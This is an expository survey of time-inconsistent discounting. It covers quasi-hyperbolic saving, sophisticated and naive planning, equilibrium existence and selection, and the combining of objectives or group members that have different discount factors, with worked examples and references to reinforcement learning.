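Edmund Phelps and Pollak introduced the quasi-hyperbolic weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on in 1968 to describe generations that each care less about all later generations than about themselves. David Laibson applied them to one person's saving in 1997. The weights are convenient because today's self and tomorrow's self disagree only about how to weigh tomorrow against later dates.

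Under geometric discounting without interest, a person saves until m(1) = δ × m(2), where m(t) is the marginal utility of spending at date t. A sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic saver must also consider what the next self will do with an extra dollar. With three dates, for example, the second self might spend a share q of the extra dollar and save the rest.

The first self gives date 2 a weight of βδ, so it values the share that the second self spends at βδ × q × m(2). The remaining share, 1 − q, reaches date 3, where each dollar is worth βδ² × m(3) to the first self. The second self saves until m(2) = βδ × m(3), so βδ² × m(3) equals δ × m(2). Adding the two parts gives the first self's saving condition:

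m(1) = (βδ × q + δ × (1 − q)) × m(2)

The factor in brackets is an average of the short-run factor βδ and the long-run factor δ, weighted by how the second self divides the dollar. The more of an extra dollar the next self would spend, the less the first self values saving it. In the three-date example, q is 2/3 and the factor is 2/3. Marginal utility is 1 divided by spending, so it is 2 at date 1 and 3 at date 2, and the condition holds.

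Economists call this condition the generalised Euler equation, after a 2001 paper by Christopher Harris and Laibson. Groneck and colleagues show that most other discount functions require another adjustment factor, because under them neighbouring selves also disagree about dates further ahead.

In richer models, q can depend on how much wealth the next self receives. A person with uncertain income who can borrow only a limited amount may then behave erratically, sometimes spending less when wealthier. Laibson and Peter Maxted found in 2023 that these irregularities disappear from a standard savings model if each period is shorter than about two weeks.

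Tyson questions Laibson's evidence that people plan like this. Laibson argued that large holdings of houses, pensions and other assets that are hard to sell suggest that people want to limit their own later choices. Tyson replies that people have other reasons to buy a house, and that governments and employers may have designed pension plans to steer people who lack foresight. He thinks economists came to assume sophistication largely because Laibson had described it as standard practice. None of the three theoretical papers that Laibson cited for this discussed whether the assumption suited any particular application.

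### When sophisticated people save more

Pollak's result assumes logarithmic satisfaction. Groneck and colleagues compare sophisticated and naive people when satisfaction has the form c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where c is spending and θ measures how quickly marginal utility falls. Doubling a person's spending halves marginal utility if θ = 1, the logarithmic case, and divides it by four if θ = 2. For every discount function, a sophisticated person saves at least as large a share of wealth as a naive one if θ is above 1, and at most as large a share if θ is below 1. The shares differ whenever the two expect different choices from their later selves.

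The table gives the percentages of initial wealth that a person spends at the three dates when β is 1/2 and δ is 1.

| θ | Precommitted | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 66.7, 26.7, 6.7 | 69.0, 24.8, 6.2 |
| 1 | 50.0, 25.0, 25.0 | 50.0, 33.3, 16.7 | 50.0, 33.3, 16.7 |
| 2 | 41.4, 29.3, 29.3 | 41.4, 34.3, 24.3 | 41.1, 34.5, 24.4 |

The naive person expects to divide the savings equally between dates 2 and 3, while the sophisticated person knows that the second self will take more than half. For the first self, this unequal division is as bad as losing 10 per cent of the savings if θ is 0.5, 5.7 per cent if θ is 1, and 2.9 per cent if θ is 2.

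Such a loss discourages saving because each dollar saved achieves less, but it also encourages saving because it leaves less to spend later, which makes each dollar that arrives more valuable. If the loss is a share f of the savings, it multiplies the value of saving another dollar by (1 − f)^(1−θ). This factor is below 1 if θ is below 1, equal to 1 if θ is 1 (logarithmic satisfaction), and above 1 if θ is above 1.

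The argument holds whether the later self spends too much or too little by the first self's standard, because either mistake is a loss. The result therefore also covers people with a beta above 1, who save more than they planned. Groneck and colleagues reject the intuition that foresight makes such people save less and present-biased people save more, because it depends on the later selves being naive, when they are sophisticated too.

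Whether telling people about their inconsistency would raise their savings thus depends on θ, and the evidence on its value is divided. Macroeconomists often use values near 2, while some studies of financial markets use values near 0.5. When Groneck and colleagues simulated a whole adult life with θ = 2, the two types' spending differed by 0.8 per cent at the start and 1.4 per cent at the end. The differences were much larger with θ = 0.5, where foresight reduces saving.

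The result holds only if each self spends a fixed share of its wealth, however much it receives. The share stays fixed when investment returns are uncertain, but generally not when wages are uncertain or borrowing is limited. If income at the last of three dates is uncertain, naive and sophisticated people save different amounts even with logarithmic utility, because the amount the first self passes on then affects the share the second self spends, and only a sophisticated person takes this into account.

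### Whether there is always an equilibrium

Backward induction always produces an equilibrium policy if there is a last date and each self has finitely many options. It can fail if there are infinitely many options. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, build on a 1973 example by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari to show that consistent planning may not be well defined in that case.

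Suppose, for example, that a person can pass on any amount up to 100 dollars to a later self. The later self saves the money if it receives less than 50 dollars, spends it at once if it receives more, and is indifferent at exactly 50. The first self wants as much as possible to be saved. If the later self spends the money when indifferent, there is no best amount to pass on, because for every amount below 50 dollars there is a larger one, still below 50, that would also be saved.

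If the later self saves when it is indifferent, 50 dollars is the best amount. But this tie-breaking rule may not work if two earlier selves want the later self to break the tie in opposite ways. The problem does not arise if money comes only in whole cents, because 49.99 is then the largest amount below 50. Gul and Pesendorfer keep infinitely many options and replace consistent planning with an approximation that always gives an answer. They show that no observation of a person's choices could distinguish the approximation from consistent planning.

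An endless future creates another problem because there is no last choice to work back from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium policy still exists under two assumptions. First, the agent must have finitely many actions and possible observations at each step, with rewards between 0 and 1. Second, for every self and every policy, the expected value of the rewards still to come must shrink towards zero over time. The second assumption restricts the environment only if a self's weights have an infinite sum, as hyperbolic weights do.

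The proof starts by setting all rewards after step 10 to zero, which makes the game finite, so backward induction finds an equilibrium. Repeating this with the cut-off at step 11, step 12 and so on gives an infinite list of policies. Because there are only finitely many ways to act in the first few steps, infinitely many of these policies must agree on those steps. Among them, infinitely many must also agree on the next few steps. Continuing in this way defines a single policy for the infinite future.

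No self can gain by departing from this policy. If one could, it would also gain in a game with a sufficiently late cut-off, because the rewards after the cut-off are worth almost nothing to it. That is impossible, because the policy for that game was an equilibrium. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no practical way to compute it, which requires separate algorithms.

### Choosing between equilibria

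The agent that always plans to stop at the next step, and never does, has exactly two equilibrium policies: stop at odd-numbered steps and wait at even ones, or the reverse. Each self counts only the present reward and the next, so its best choice is the opposite of what the next self will do. If the next self will stop, waiting is better because the next reward is larger. If the next self will wait, this self must stop to get any reward it counts.

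Under the odd policy, the agent stops immediately and receives 1/2. Under the even policy, it stops at step 2 and receives 2/3. Either is far better than the naive agent's endless delay. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between the two equilibria because it moves first, and that it would choose the even policy.

But the second self might reason the same way. Under the even policy, it stops and takes 2/3. If it can choose an equilibrium, it will prefer the odd policy, under which it waits and the third self stops and takes 3/4. The third self then has the same reason to return to the even policy. If every self can choose its favourite equilibrium, the agent never stops, even though each self is sophisticated. Each equilibrium is stable when a self considers changing only its own action, but not when it can also change what it expects all the others to do.

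Lattimore and Hutter consider the choice between equilibria surprisingly understudied and see it as another reason to give an agent time-consistent discounting. Asheim (1997) had argued in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* that consistent planning requires a stricter condition than subgame-perfect equilibrium. He connected the problem to renegotiation in groups, where people who have agreed on one equilibrium may later all prefer to switch to another.

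In *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015) study agents that decide in continuous time when to stop a process. The agent starts with any stopping policy, such as the naive one. At each moment, it compares stopping now with continuing, assuming that all its later selves follow that policy. These choices form a new policy, and the agent repeats the comparison until the policy no longer changes. Under suitable conditions, the final policy is an equilibrium, and which equilibrium the agent reaches can depend on the policy it started with.

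In their example, a smoker has a fixed lifetime, and the cost of quitting grows by about 65 per cent a year. A smoker who never quits bears that cost at death, as a painful end. The smoker multiplies a cost t years away by 1/(1 + t). The discounted cost is lowest for quitting in a year, at 0.82 times the cost of quitting today, so a naive smoker always plans to quit in a year and never does.

Applying the method to this naive policy, the smoker compares quitting now with smoking until death. Smoking until death is better only if fewer than about 2.5 years remain, so the revised policy is to quit at once if more time is left. Applying the method again doesn't change this policy, because a smoker with ten years left, for example, now expects to quit a moment later anyway and gains nothing by delaying.

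The same procedure never settles for the agent with the two-step horizon. Each self should stop now if no later self will stop, but wait if every later self will stop, so the policy alternates between always stopping and never stopping. Huang and Nguyen-Huu restrict their theory to discount functions with decreasing impatience, such as hyperbolic ones. This excludes a constant horizon, whose weights drop suddenly from full to zero.

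### When foresight makes the agent worse off

A sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this by reversing their example of the four Saturday films. A person now has a ticket for just one of the films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and beta is again 1/2. The pleasure is immediate, so the person is tempted to go too early.

The naive person waits on the first Saturday because half of 13, or 6.5, is more than 3, and waits again on the second because 6.5 is more than 5. On the third Saturday they go, because 8 is more than 6.5. The sophisticated person knows that they would go on the third Saturday if they still had the ticket. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore be worth only half of 8, or 4, which is less than 5, so they would go then. On the first Saturday, waiting is worth only half of 5, or 2.5, which is less than 3, so they go to the first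 film.

The sophisticated person gets the worst film because they correctly expect to be impatient. Valued from the first Saturday, the naive person's film is worth 4, the sophisticated person's is worth 3, and a commitment to the last film would be worth 6.5. O'Donoghue and Rabin call acting too early like this preproperation. In the version with the report, foresight helped because it stopped the person from expecting to do an unpleasant task later.

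An accurate prediction cannot harm the self that makes it, if nothing else changes. If only the first self in the cinema example were sophisticated, it would predict that its naive successors would wait until the third Saturday, and it would wait too. The harm arises because the later selves also have foresight. The second self would go early because it knows what the third would do, so the first has no reason to wait.

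### What the agent needs to know

Lattimore and Hutter point out that consistent planning requires the agent to know, at every step, the discount functions of all its later selves. An agent with sliding discounting can meet this requirement because all its later selves use the function it uses now. But an agent whose discount factor changes with age has to predict functions it has never used.

In the example with values of 5, 8 and 9, the second self takes the immediate 3 because it gives the last date only one third of the weight it gives the present. It would wait if that fraction were above two thirds. If the first self wrongly believes that the fraction is 0.7, it continues to the second choice expecting 9 and gets 5, as the naive agent does. If it is unsure whether the second self will wait, continuing is worth more than the certain 8 only if the chance of waiting is above 75 per cent.

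O'Donoghue and Rabin later studied what they call partial naivety, in which people know they will be impatient but underestimate how much. Tyson expects any satisfactory account of human choice to combine elements of naivety and sophistication. The agent also has to know how much its later selves foresee. In the cinema example, the first self should go at once if the second is sophisticated and wait if it is naive, even though beta is the same in both cases.

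### Why one discount function may not explain the policy

Lattimore and Hutter show that an equilibrium policy is sometimes not the best policy under any compromise between the selves' discount functions. In their counterexample, the agent first randomly enters one of two versions of the problem with values of 5, 8 and 9. One version is unchanged, and the other lowers the immediate reward at the second choice from 3 to 1.

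In the unchanged version, the sophisticated agent takes the 4 at the start. In the altered version, the second self values the immediate reward at 3 and the patient option at 6, so it waits. The first self can therefore go on to the second choice and get 9. Making one of the rewards smaller leads the agent to choose the branch that contains it.

An agent that maximises a single weighted sum would not behave like this. Reducing a reward cannot raise the value of the best plan in a branch, so an agent that rejected the branch when the reward was 3 would have no reason to choose it when the reward is 1. The only exception is an exact tie, in which any choice is optimal. The sophisticated agent benefits from the smaller reward because it no longer tempts the second self.

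In the savings problem with logarithmic satisfaction, however, a single unchanging set of preferences can explain the spending that naive and sophisticated people share. Selden and Wei report this result, which John Donaldson and Larry Selden obtained in 1981. In the three-date example, suppose both selves gave the dates weights of 3, 2 and 1. The first self would choose to spend 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the second self, with 1/2 left and weights of 2 and 1, would keep to the plan. Someone who saw only the spending could not tell this person from the sophisticated one, but an offer to lock in a plan would distinguish them. The sophisticated person would pay up to 2.9 per cent of their wealth to commit to equal spending at dates 2 and 3, while the person with fixed weights would pay nothing.

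## Several objectives with different discount factors

An agent can be time-inconsistent even if each of its objectives has a constant discount factor. For example, a household robot may serve two people who are not equally patient, or one person may discount career and leisure at different rates. If the agent adds up objectives with different discount factors, the sum does not discount geometrically.

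### Always working tomorrow

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 under an objective with gamma = 0.5, so its value falls by half for each day it is delayed. A day of work earns 0.3 under an objective with gamma = 0.9, so its value falls by only a tenth for each day of delay. The agent calculates the value of a plan under each objective and adds the two values.

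| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow, however, the agent has the same choice and the same two objectives, so it puts off work by another day. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

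On day 1, the agent values play on day 2 at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work on day 2 at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work on day 2. When day 2 arrives, it discounts neither reward and prefers play, which is worth 0.5, to work, which is worth 0.3. An agent with only one of the two objectives would never change its plan.

Every self values endless play at 1.00 and endless work at 3.00, so every self is worse off if the agent always plays. Foresight may not prevent this, because play adds more than work to today's value whatever the later selves do. If the number of days is finite, backward induction therefore leads the agent to play every day. If it is infinite, there are other equilibrium policies. For example, each self can work as long as all earlier selves have worked, and play if any earlier self has played. Under this policy, a self that plays first gets 1.00 instead of 3.00, so each self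 chooses to work.

### How the discount factor of a sum rises

The cause is easiest to see when the same rewards count under both objectives. If the objectives have equal weight, a reward t steps away has the weight

(0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)/2

The weights are 1, 0.70, 0.53, 0.427 and so on. The discount factor is 0.70 for the first step, 0.757 for the second and 0.806 for the third, and keeps rising towards 0.9.

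Each of these factors is an average of 0.5 and 0.9, but the shares in the average change with delay. At no delay, each objective supplies half of the weight. The patient objective supplies 85 per cent at a delay of three steps and nearly all of it at ten, because the impatient objective's weights shrink much faster. When the agent replans, it starts again with equal shares. This is sliding discounting with a changing discount factor, which Strotz's theorem shows to be time-inconsistent.

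Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose the option with the larger total discounted satisfaction. If they can each have 10 units of satisfaction today or 15 tomorrow, the totals are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait.

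Jackson and Yariv prove that this happens in any group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, provided that the members get the same satisfaction from the same consumption and at least two with different discount factors have positive weight. The group's discount factor rises with delay towards that of its most patient member. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight at delay t is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic formula with k = 1. Uncertainty about a constant risk of dying can produce hyperbolic weights in the same way.

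In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about uncertain interest rates. Suppose the rate will be either 1 or 7 per cent forever, with equal probability. The expected present value of a future dollar is the average of its present values at the two rates. For the first year, this average implies a rate of 3.9 per cent. Between year 100 and year 101 the implied rate is only 1.02 per cent, because at 7 per cent a dollar that far in the future is worth almost nothing today.

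A falling rate of this kind does not by itself make an agent inconsistent, because an agent who later learns the true rate has new information, which a plan can allow for. The work-and-play agent, by contrast, learns nothing between day 1 and day 2.

### What a combined objective should satisfy

Pitis asks whether any other way of combining objectives would avoid the problem. He considers rankings of prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, and sets four requirements:

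- Expected utility: the ranking satisfies the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for choice under risk. The agent can then give every prospect a value and rank gambles by their expected value.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks what to do from tomorrow on in the same way today as it will tomorrow.
- Pareto indifference: if two prospects are equally good under every objective, the agent is indifferent between them.
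- Technical conditions: the method works for any set of objectives, and every objective makes a difference to the result.

Expected utility and dynamic consistency apply to each objective as well as to the combined ranking. Pitis requires only that the combined ranking be indifferent between two prospects when every objective is, to allow for objectives whose preference for a prospect should count against it. For example, if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the agent may want to do the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

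Two earlier theorems turn these requirements into formulas. Expected utility and dynamic consistency together imply that the value of taking an action and then following a policy is

reward + discount factor × expected value of following the policy from the next state

This is the usual recursive formula of reinforcement learning, except that the discount factor may depend on the state and the action. The other theorem is by the economist John Harsanyi (1955). If the objectives and the combined ranking all have expected-utility values, Pareto indifference implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant. The weights are the same for every state and policy.

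Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Pitis accepts this by having the agent apply its own probabilities to everyone's objectives, although people may disagree about what is likely to happen.

### Why the discount factors must be equal

By Pitis's impossibility theorem, no combined ranking can meet all four requirements when the objectives may have different discount factors, except in problems with too few distinct policies for the proof to work.

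The proof uses two objectives with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, and a combined ranking with discount factor γ. The agent takes some action today and can then continue with policy A, B or C. Under objective 1, A is better than C and C is better than B. Under objective 2, the order is reversed. Adding a constant to all of an objective's values doesn't change any choice, so we can set the value of C to zero under both objectives.

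Consider a lottery in which the agent follows A with probability p and B otherwise. Let V₁ and V₂ be the lottery's values from tomorrow on under the two objectives. For each objective, some p makes the lottery exactly as good as C. Since the method has to work for any objectives, we can choose two for which these probabilities differ.

How much better is it, from today's point of view, to continue with the lottery than with C? Today's reward is the same either way, so it cancels out. We can discount under each objective and then add, which gives

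w₁ × γ₁ × V₁ + w₂ × γ₂ × V₂

Or we can add first and then discount, which gives

γ × (w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂)

Both calculations are valid, so their results must be equal for every p. When p is such that V₁ is zero, the equation reduces to w₂ × γ₂ × V₂ = γ × w₂ × V₂. Since neither w₂ nor V₂ is zero, γ₂ must equal γ. When p is such that V₂ is zero, γ₁ must equal γ by the same argument, so the two objectives must have the same discount factor.

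Suppose that both weights are 1, γ₁ is 0.5 and γ₂ is 0.9. Under objective 1, A is worth 1 and B is worth −1. Under objective 2, A is worth −1 and B is worth 3. With p = 1/2, V₁ is 0 and V₂ is 1, and the two calculations agree only if γ = 0.9. With p = 3/4, V₁ is 0.5 and V₂ is 0, and they agree only if γ = 0.5.

If all objectives share a discount factor, a weighted sum meets every requirement. Pitis points out that earlier methods for merging several MDPs assumed equal discount factors without justifying the assumption. He also extends the result to programs that choose actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely, but defends it only on practical grounds.

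### Weights that change at every step

None of the four requirements mentions the past, but the proof uses the same weights w₁ and w₂ before and after the action. Pitis escapes the impossibility by letting the weights depend on the agent's history. If w₁′ and w₂′ are the weights after the action, the equations from the proof become

w₁ × γ₁ = γ × w₁′ and w₂ × γ₂ = γ × w₂′

An agent that has several objectives with different discount factors can stay time-consistent, whatever those factors are, by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. It may also rescale all the weights by a common number.

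In the example, both weights are 1 on day 1. On day 2 the weight of play is 0.5 and the weight of work is 0.9, so a day of play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent therefore works on day 2, as it planned. On day 3 play is worth 0.125 and work is worth 0.243, and the ratio of work's value to play's keeps growing after that.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem explains why the original agent needs this correction. Starting afresh on day 2 doubles the weight of all future play but multiplies the weight of all future work by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Neither change would matter to an agent with a single objective, but here the multipliers differ, which shifts the agent's preferences towards play.

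The combined reward is no longer Markovian, meaning that it depends on more than the current state and action. Tracking the whole history would require an enormous number of states, so Pitis's agent stores only one number for each objective, its accumulated discount relative to γ, and updates it at every step. Once the state includes these numbers, the reward is Markovian again and standard methods apply.

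Pitis introduces the idea by saying the agent must keep track of past play. With constant discount factors, though, the stored numbers depend only on how many steps have passed. An agent that worked on day 1 by mistake would still work on day 2, because the weights would be 0.5 and 0.9 either way. The agent's past actions affect the weights only if the discount factors depend on states or actions.

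### The first period's preferences rule for ever

An agent that follows this rule always does what the self at date 1 wanted. John Ferejohn and Talbot Page showed in 1978 that dynamic consistency, together with some mild conditions, makes the first period a dictator over all later ones. Pitis remarks that this is practically what dynamic consistency means. He considers this result a strong reason not to use dynamic consistency to set policy for the distant future, because later generations should not have to follow their ancestors' preferences.

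Treating every period as a generation and giving each generation's utility a positive weight does not help much. With infinitely many generations and bounded utilities, the total weight has to be finite, so some finite group of early generations outweighs all the others together. Ignoring dates altogether can rule out a change that benefits one self and harms none. The best policy that treats every day alike is to work every day, which is worth 3.00 to each self. Playing on day 1 would raise the first self's value to 3.20 without lowering the value for any later self.

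The simpler of the two compromises Pitis proposes is to commit for N steps and then reset the weights. An agent that keeps doing this plays once every N steps. If it plays once and then works for 30 days, the first self already has 3.09, whatever happens afterwards, which is more than endless work would give it.

The other compromise is historical discounting, in which the influence of earlier preferences fades gradually. At each step, the new weight of an objective is

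η × (old weight × its discount factor/γ) + (1 − η) × weight under present preferences

where η is a number between 0 and 1. With η = 1, the first period rules for ever. With η = 0, the agent considers only its present preferences, like a naive agent.

Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which the agent's preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually shifts from wanting to play constantly to wanting to play only once every ten steps.

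| η | What the agent does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the first self loses almost nothing and the agent still adopts the new preferences eventually. But the last column shows the result only for the first self. By step 10 the new preferences have fully replaced the old ones, and the self at that step would most like to play at once and then every ten steps, which it values at 3.31. It gets 3.18 if η is 0.9 and 3.00 if η is 0.98, which is hardly more than if the agent never played again. Raising η from 0.9 to 0.98 gives the first self 0.09 more and this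 later self about 0.18 less. Pitis's axioms don't determine which η is right.

The axioms also leave the combined discount factor γ undetermined. If the agent follows the first period's plan exactly, the choice of γ doesn't affect its behaviour, because changing γ rescales all the weights equally. With historical discounting the choice matters, because the agent adds new weights to old ones and their relative size depends on the scale. Pitis mentions setting γ to the highest individual discount factor, or rescaling the weights to sum to 1 at every step. In the original example with η = 0.88, the agent plays again on day 2 under the first option and works under the second. Pitis regards the choice as an ethical question, and warns against accepting an answer only because it seems to work.

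### Groups that choose together

Economists had already seen the same conflict within groups of people. In the 1960s, Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein noted that it is hard to find a single discount rate for a society whose members differ in patience.

Jackson and Yariv prove a general version for groups whose members share one stream of consumption. They require unanimity, so the group prefers one stream to another if all its members do. They also require that adding the same consumption to the front of two streams never changes which one the group prefers, and that the group ignores dates on which the two streams are the same. When the members' discount factors differ, only a dictatorial rule, under which the group follows a single member, satisfies all three conditions. Which member the group follows may depend on the preferences in the group.

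An obvious compromise would be to give the group a discount factor between those of its members. The table shows three streams of consumption over three days and their values to people with different discount factors.

| Consumption on the three days | gamma = 0 | gamma = 0.5 | gamma = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

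Suppose a group has two members, with discount factors of 0 and 1, and uses their average, 0.5. Both members prefer receiving 11, 4 and 16 on three successive days to receiving 10 each day, the impatient member because the first amount is larger and the patient member because the total is larger. The group nevertheless chooses 10 each day, violating unanimity, because its discount factor gives the loss on the second day more weight relative to the gains than either member does.

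Voting does not help either. If all three people in the table vote, one majority prefers 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10, and another prefers 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16. But a third majority prefers 10, 10, 10 to 12, 4, 13, which completes a cycle. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles arise under majority rule whenever the possible streams are varied enough and no majority shares a discount factor, so the member with the middle discount factor has no special power.

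In *The aggregation of preferences*, Zuber (2011) studies when a group can respect its members' shared preferences, stay time-consistent and ignore the past. Each member's utility must be additive, and the group must maximise a weighted sum of these utilities. The group's preferences can be stationary only if all members also have the same constant discount rate. Zuber concludes that people are unlikely to meet these conditions. Jackson and Yariv explain that a planner has more freedom in Zuber's setting than in theirs because each person can have a separate stream of consumption.

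### An experiment with coloured tokens

Jackson and Yariv's *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) also tested how people choose for others who differ in patience. A subject acted as a planner and chose between bundles of blue, red and grey tokens for a group, with the colours standing for three dates. A group member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for each blue token, 0.9 cents for each red one and 0.81 cents for each grey one.

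This design gave every group member a known, constant discount factor. Actual payment delays could not have ensured this, because people don't have to spend a payment when they receive it and may be time-inconsistent even when choosing only for themselves.

One choice was between 105 blue tokens and 160 red ones, and another was between 105 red and 160 grey. For two members with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, a planner who adds up the payments would take the 105 blue tokens in the first choice, by 210 cents to 208, and the 160 grey tokens in the second, by 142.4 cents to 136.5.

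About three quarters of the planners showed this present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Roughly a third chose as if they cared only about the total. The others also seemed to care how unequal the payments were, and those who cared most about this showed no single pattern of inconsistency.

Participants in the experiment did not reconsider their choices later. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, therefore argue that the experiment tests stationarity, not time-consistency. It is still good evidence that people who add up others' interests do not discount geometrically.

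### Time-consistency without time invariance

Millner and Heal make the same objection to the theorem. In Halevy's terms, Jackson and Yariv show that a group that gives weight to the preferences of more than one member cannot have stationary preferences. Inconsistency necessarily follows only if the group's preferences are also time-invariant, which Jackson and Yariv implicitly assume.

If the group gives up time invariance, it can be time-consistent. Millner and Heal prove that a group that maximises a weighted sum is time-consistent exactly when each member's weight is proportional to

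initial weight × (member's discount factor)ᵗ

at date t. This is Pitis's rule of multiplying each weight by its own discount factor at every step. Applied to Constantine and Patience, it gives each of them half the weight at first. After five days Constantine's share is 9 per cent, and after ten it is less than 1 per cent.

Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to giving the two constant weights and counting everything that has happened to them since the start. Constantine's influence over later days falls because the plan favoured him on the early ones, so the arrangement is fairer to him than it looks.

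Their example is a pair of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit money at age 60. A planner gives each half. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-consistent planner leaves things as they are. A time-invariant planner ignores the past, sees that Bertha now has more money than Ada, and divides what is left equally again. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair to Bertha.

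Millner and Heal reach a different conclusion about a country that discovers oil and has to decide how much to extract in each period. The citizens who decide change over time. They differ in how much they care about later generations, and each generation weighs only the opinions of those alive. Past citizens have no vote, so time invariance describes the likely outcome better than time-consistency does. Millner and Heal do not claim that a country ought to decide this way.

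Some evidence comes from households, whose members mostly stay the same. Abi Adams and colleagues found in 2014 that a model with one common discount factor and constant weights for the members did not fit what households bought. A model in which the weights shift over time fitted much better. Adams and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that differences in patience make households inconsistent. Millner and Heal reply that a consistent household would also have shifting weights, provided they shift according to Millner and Heal's formula.

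### Markov decision processes with several discount factors

Operations researchers have studied sums of this kind without treating them as a conflict. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, point out that production costs may fall at one rate as a manufacturer gains experience, while the manufacturer discounts money at the interest rate. The two rates are unrelated, so the total cost is a sum with two discount factors. The problem is to find the best policy when the manufacturer values everything from the starting date.

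An ordinary MDP with one discount factor and finitely many states and actions always has an optimal stationary policy, which is one that treats the same state the same way on every date. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that with several discount factors, stationary policies may not come close to the best value. In the work-and-play example, an agent that plays with the same probability p every day gets 3 − 2p on average, which is at most 3.00, while playing once and then working is worth 3.20.

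The best policy may therefore depend on the date, but in a finite MDP there is always a best policy that becomes stationary after some step. By then, the objective with the highest discount factor outweighs the others so heavily that they can only break ties. The agent can follow the best stationary policy from that step on and work backwards to find the earlier actions. In the example, that step is day 2.

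Feinberg and Shwartz reduce the problem to a standard one by adding the date to the state. When the discount factors are constant, the date can replace Pitis's stored numbers, because those numbers can be calculated from it.

The reduction works only if every objective is discounted. Suppose the agent cared about the long-run average of its rewards from work instead of their discounted sum. Each extra day of play before it starts working would increase the value from play and leave the long-run average unchanged, so it should always postpone work by one more day. But if it never works, the average is zero. No policy is therefore best, and an agent can play forever without making a mistake at any single step.

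In a *constrained* problem, the agent maximises one such sum while keeping others above given levels. A best policy may then have to randomise, choosing some actions at random with given probabilities. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that if at least one policy meets the constraints, there is a best one that randomises only before some step. Its randomisation adds at most as many actions as there are constraints.

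### Which requirement to give up

Most of these results agree on the mathematics and differ in which requirement they drop.

| Source | Requirement given up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis, changing weights | Weights that ignore the past | The agent then keeps its plans and respects every objective |
| Pitis, historical discounting | Part of dynamic consistency | The first period should not rule for ever |
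| Zuber | None, but shows how strict the conditions are | People are unlikely to meet them |
| Jackson and Yariv | Time-consistency, in the sense that includes stationarity | The alternative is a dictator |
| Millner and Heal | Time invariance, for a fixed group | A fair division takes account of what people have already had |
| Feinberg and Shwartz | Stationary policies | They value everything from the starting date |

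Millner and Heal's distinction between fixed and changing groups helps with this choice. If the same people remain throughout, as in a household, changing the weights seems fair because those who lose influence later have already had their share. If new people keep arriving, they have had nothing in return for the influence that an old plan denies them, so historical discounting makes more sense.

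Giving all the objectives the same discount factor would also remove the inconsistency, but it could change the decision completely. In the work-and-play example, play earns 0.5 a day and work earns 0.3, so with any common discount factor the best plan is to play every day. The agent would keep to that plan, but the plan would still be worth only 1.00 under the original two discount factors. Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct discount factor that an agent should apply to everybody, whatever their own preferences.

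## Where ordinary reinforcement learning is and is not time-consistent

Most reinforcement-learning programs maximise a single sum of rewards with one constant discount factor, so by Strotz's theorem their discounting does not cause them to abandon a plan. But some common methods change the factor during training, ignore rewards beyond a moving horizon, or add up rewards with different factors. These methods cause reversals only if the agent weighs the same future rewards differently at different times within the same episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

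### The Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the value of following a given policy from state s onwards. With a constant discount factor, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = reward for this step + γ × expected V(next state)

The equation comes from grouping the terms of the discounted sum. If a plan earns r₁ today, r₂ tomorrow and so on, its value today is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r₁ + γ × (r₂ + γr₃ + …)

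The expression in brackets equals the value tomorrow's self will assign to the rest of the plan. Today's self multiplies this value by the same γ for every plan, so it ranks the possible continuations the same way tomorrow's self will.

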